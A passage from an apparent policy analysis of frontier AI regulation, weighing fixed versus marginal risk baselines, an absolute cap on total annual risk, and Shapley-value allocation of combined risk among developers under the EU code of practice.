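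Defences change as well. A model might be far better than 2023 tools at exploiting certain software flaws, but pose little danger if developers have since fixed those flaws. Evaluators could deal with this by keeping the 2023 tools as the baseline but testing against current defences.

A fixed baseline also can't show whether withholding a particular model would help. Eventually every new model may be far above the baseline, including models that add nothing to what people can freely download. Developers could report both comparisons, using the fixed baseline to decide what protections a model needs and marginal risk to estimate what delaying its release would achieve.

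### Limiting the total risk

An absolute limit would stop small increases in risk from adding up indefinitely. If the annual risk starts at 1%, grows by a tenth with each release and must stay below 2%, the eighth release would break the limit. Because the limit is meant to cap the total risk, it would apply to that release even if the developer objected that each of the previous seven had raised the risk by the same percentage.

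The risk is hard to estimate accurately enough. If the true starting level were 3%, the risk would have been over the limit before the first release. If it were 0.33%, reaching the limit would take 19 releases. A threefold error in either direction could therefore make the limit far too loose or far too strict.

Limiting the risk each company adds also does not limit the total risk. In a statement included in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, the chairs who led the drafting of the EU code's safety chapter said they expected about 5 to 15 providers to fall under its rules on systemic risk. If each could add 0.2 percentage points to the annual risk, together they could add 1 to 3 points.

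To limit the total, a regulator would have to estimate the companies' combined risk and divide responsibility for it. Adding up their marginal risks would not work, since the two companies that cited each other would both report zero. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, averages the risk each company adds across every order in which they could have released their models. Whichever of the two went first would add one percentage point and the other would add none, so each would be responsible for half a point, and the shares would add up to the combined risk.

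This requires an estimate of the risk for every combination of companies. There are four combinations for two companies but 1,024 for ten, so a regulator would need to simplify. It would also need confidential information from all of them. The EU's AI Office is better placed than most to collect it, because signatories to the code have to send it their model reports. But in July 2025 the chairs warned that nobody there had the job of following developments at the frontier, and recommended creating a team to do so. Even with that team, the office could only estimate the risk from companies that do not report to it, and one of them could add enough risk to reach the limit.
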